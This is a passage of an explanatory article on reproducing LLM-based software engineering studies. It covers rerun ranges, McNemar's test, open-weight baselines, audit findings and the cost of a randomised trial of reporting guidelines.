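12.2 ± 2.26 × 1.9 / √10 = 12.2 ± 1.4,

or 10.8 to 13.6 points. A second team that can afford only one run needs a wider range, because a single run varies more than an average:

12.2 ± 2.26 × 1.9 × √(1 + 1/10) = 12.2 ± 4.5,

or 7.7 to 16.7 points. If its result is outside this range, the set-up has probably changed. The authors should publish both ranges and all ten results, so that others can calculate the range for any number of runs.

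More runs don't make the result more representative of other problems. In the original worked example, renaming broke 20 of 100 correct answers, which gave a margin of error of about 8 points. To halve that margin, the team would need about 400 correctly solved problems.

If a team can do only one run, it can still test whether the renaming lowered the score. Baltes and colleagues suggest McNemar's test for results that are either right or wrong. The test uses only the problems whose result changed, and compares how many answers became wrong with how many became right. If 20 became wrong and none became right, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 times in a million. If 20 became wrong and 15 became right, as in the second version of the example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

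A large audit may not be able to work out a separate number of runs for every study. Angermeir and colleagues therefore set the same limits on runs and cost for all the studies they reran. Any such rule is acceptable if the team sets it in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until its defence looks effective will eventually get that result.

### Is an open-weight baseline worth the trouble?

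Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers who test a proprietary model also test an open one, and report how often the two agree. Results from the open model can help explain a failed reproduction, though they can't make the proprietary result reproducible. If a second team gets the published figure for the open model but not for the proprietary one, the shared attack and scoring code probably works, and the most likely cause is a change in the proprietary model or its service. If both figures differ from the published ones, the team should check the shared code first.

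The guidelines mention the costs in hardware and skill but don't estimate them. At the speed and price assumed in the earlier cost example, a model with 7 billion weights would generate the answers for the renaming experiment in about 14 minutes, for less than a dollar. A very large model on 16 GPUs would cost about $11, plus the cost of the time needed to load it. Long agent runs would cost far more.

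Skill is the larger obstacle, because researchers have to choose the right template, engine and number format. Mistakes can look like weaknesses in the model, as the wrong template did for DeepSeek-Coder, and a badly run baseline can make the proprietary model look better than it is. Renting the open model from a hosting company avoids most of this work, but then researchers can't be sure which weights they are testing.

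For tests based on fixed prompts, the baseline is nearly always worth including. It is harder to justify when a study depends on something only one product can do, or when human participants would have to repeat every task with a second model. Baltes and colleagues accept both as reasons to leave it out.

### Does following the guidance work?

Nobody has shown that studies following these guidelines can be reproduced more often. Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines through meetings and expert review, and Siddiq and colleagues did not test their scale by rerunning papers at each level. The evidence is better for some individual items. For example, experiments by Evertz and colleagues showed that results can change with the snapshot or the quantised file.

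Angermeir, who co-wrote the guidelines, also led the audit that came closest to testing them. His team expected studies that followed the guidelines to reproduce better. But in the five studies it reran, the team found no link between successful reproduction and having an artefact badge, stating an exact model version or comparing several models. The log-file study, whose rerun came closest to its published results, was the only one of the five that did not compare models.

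However, five studies could not have revealed a link. Even if the two that reproduced in part had both named their model version and the other three had not, the probability of that pattern arising by chance would be

1 / C(5, 2) = 1/10,

which is above the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also left out the 13 studies that never ran, many of which had problems that good records would have prevented.

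A proper test of whether a full record helps would randomly give reproduction teams either that record or only what a typical paper provides. Muttakin and colleagues found a 14% reproduction rate for software engineering artefacts in general. If that rate held for studies without the full record, and 40% reproduced with it, the trial would need about 42 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the average cost of the five reruns, the API fees would be about $10,000. The labour would probably cost more, since Muttakin and colleagues spent an average of 6.5 hours on each artefact.
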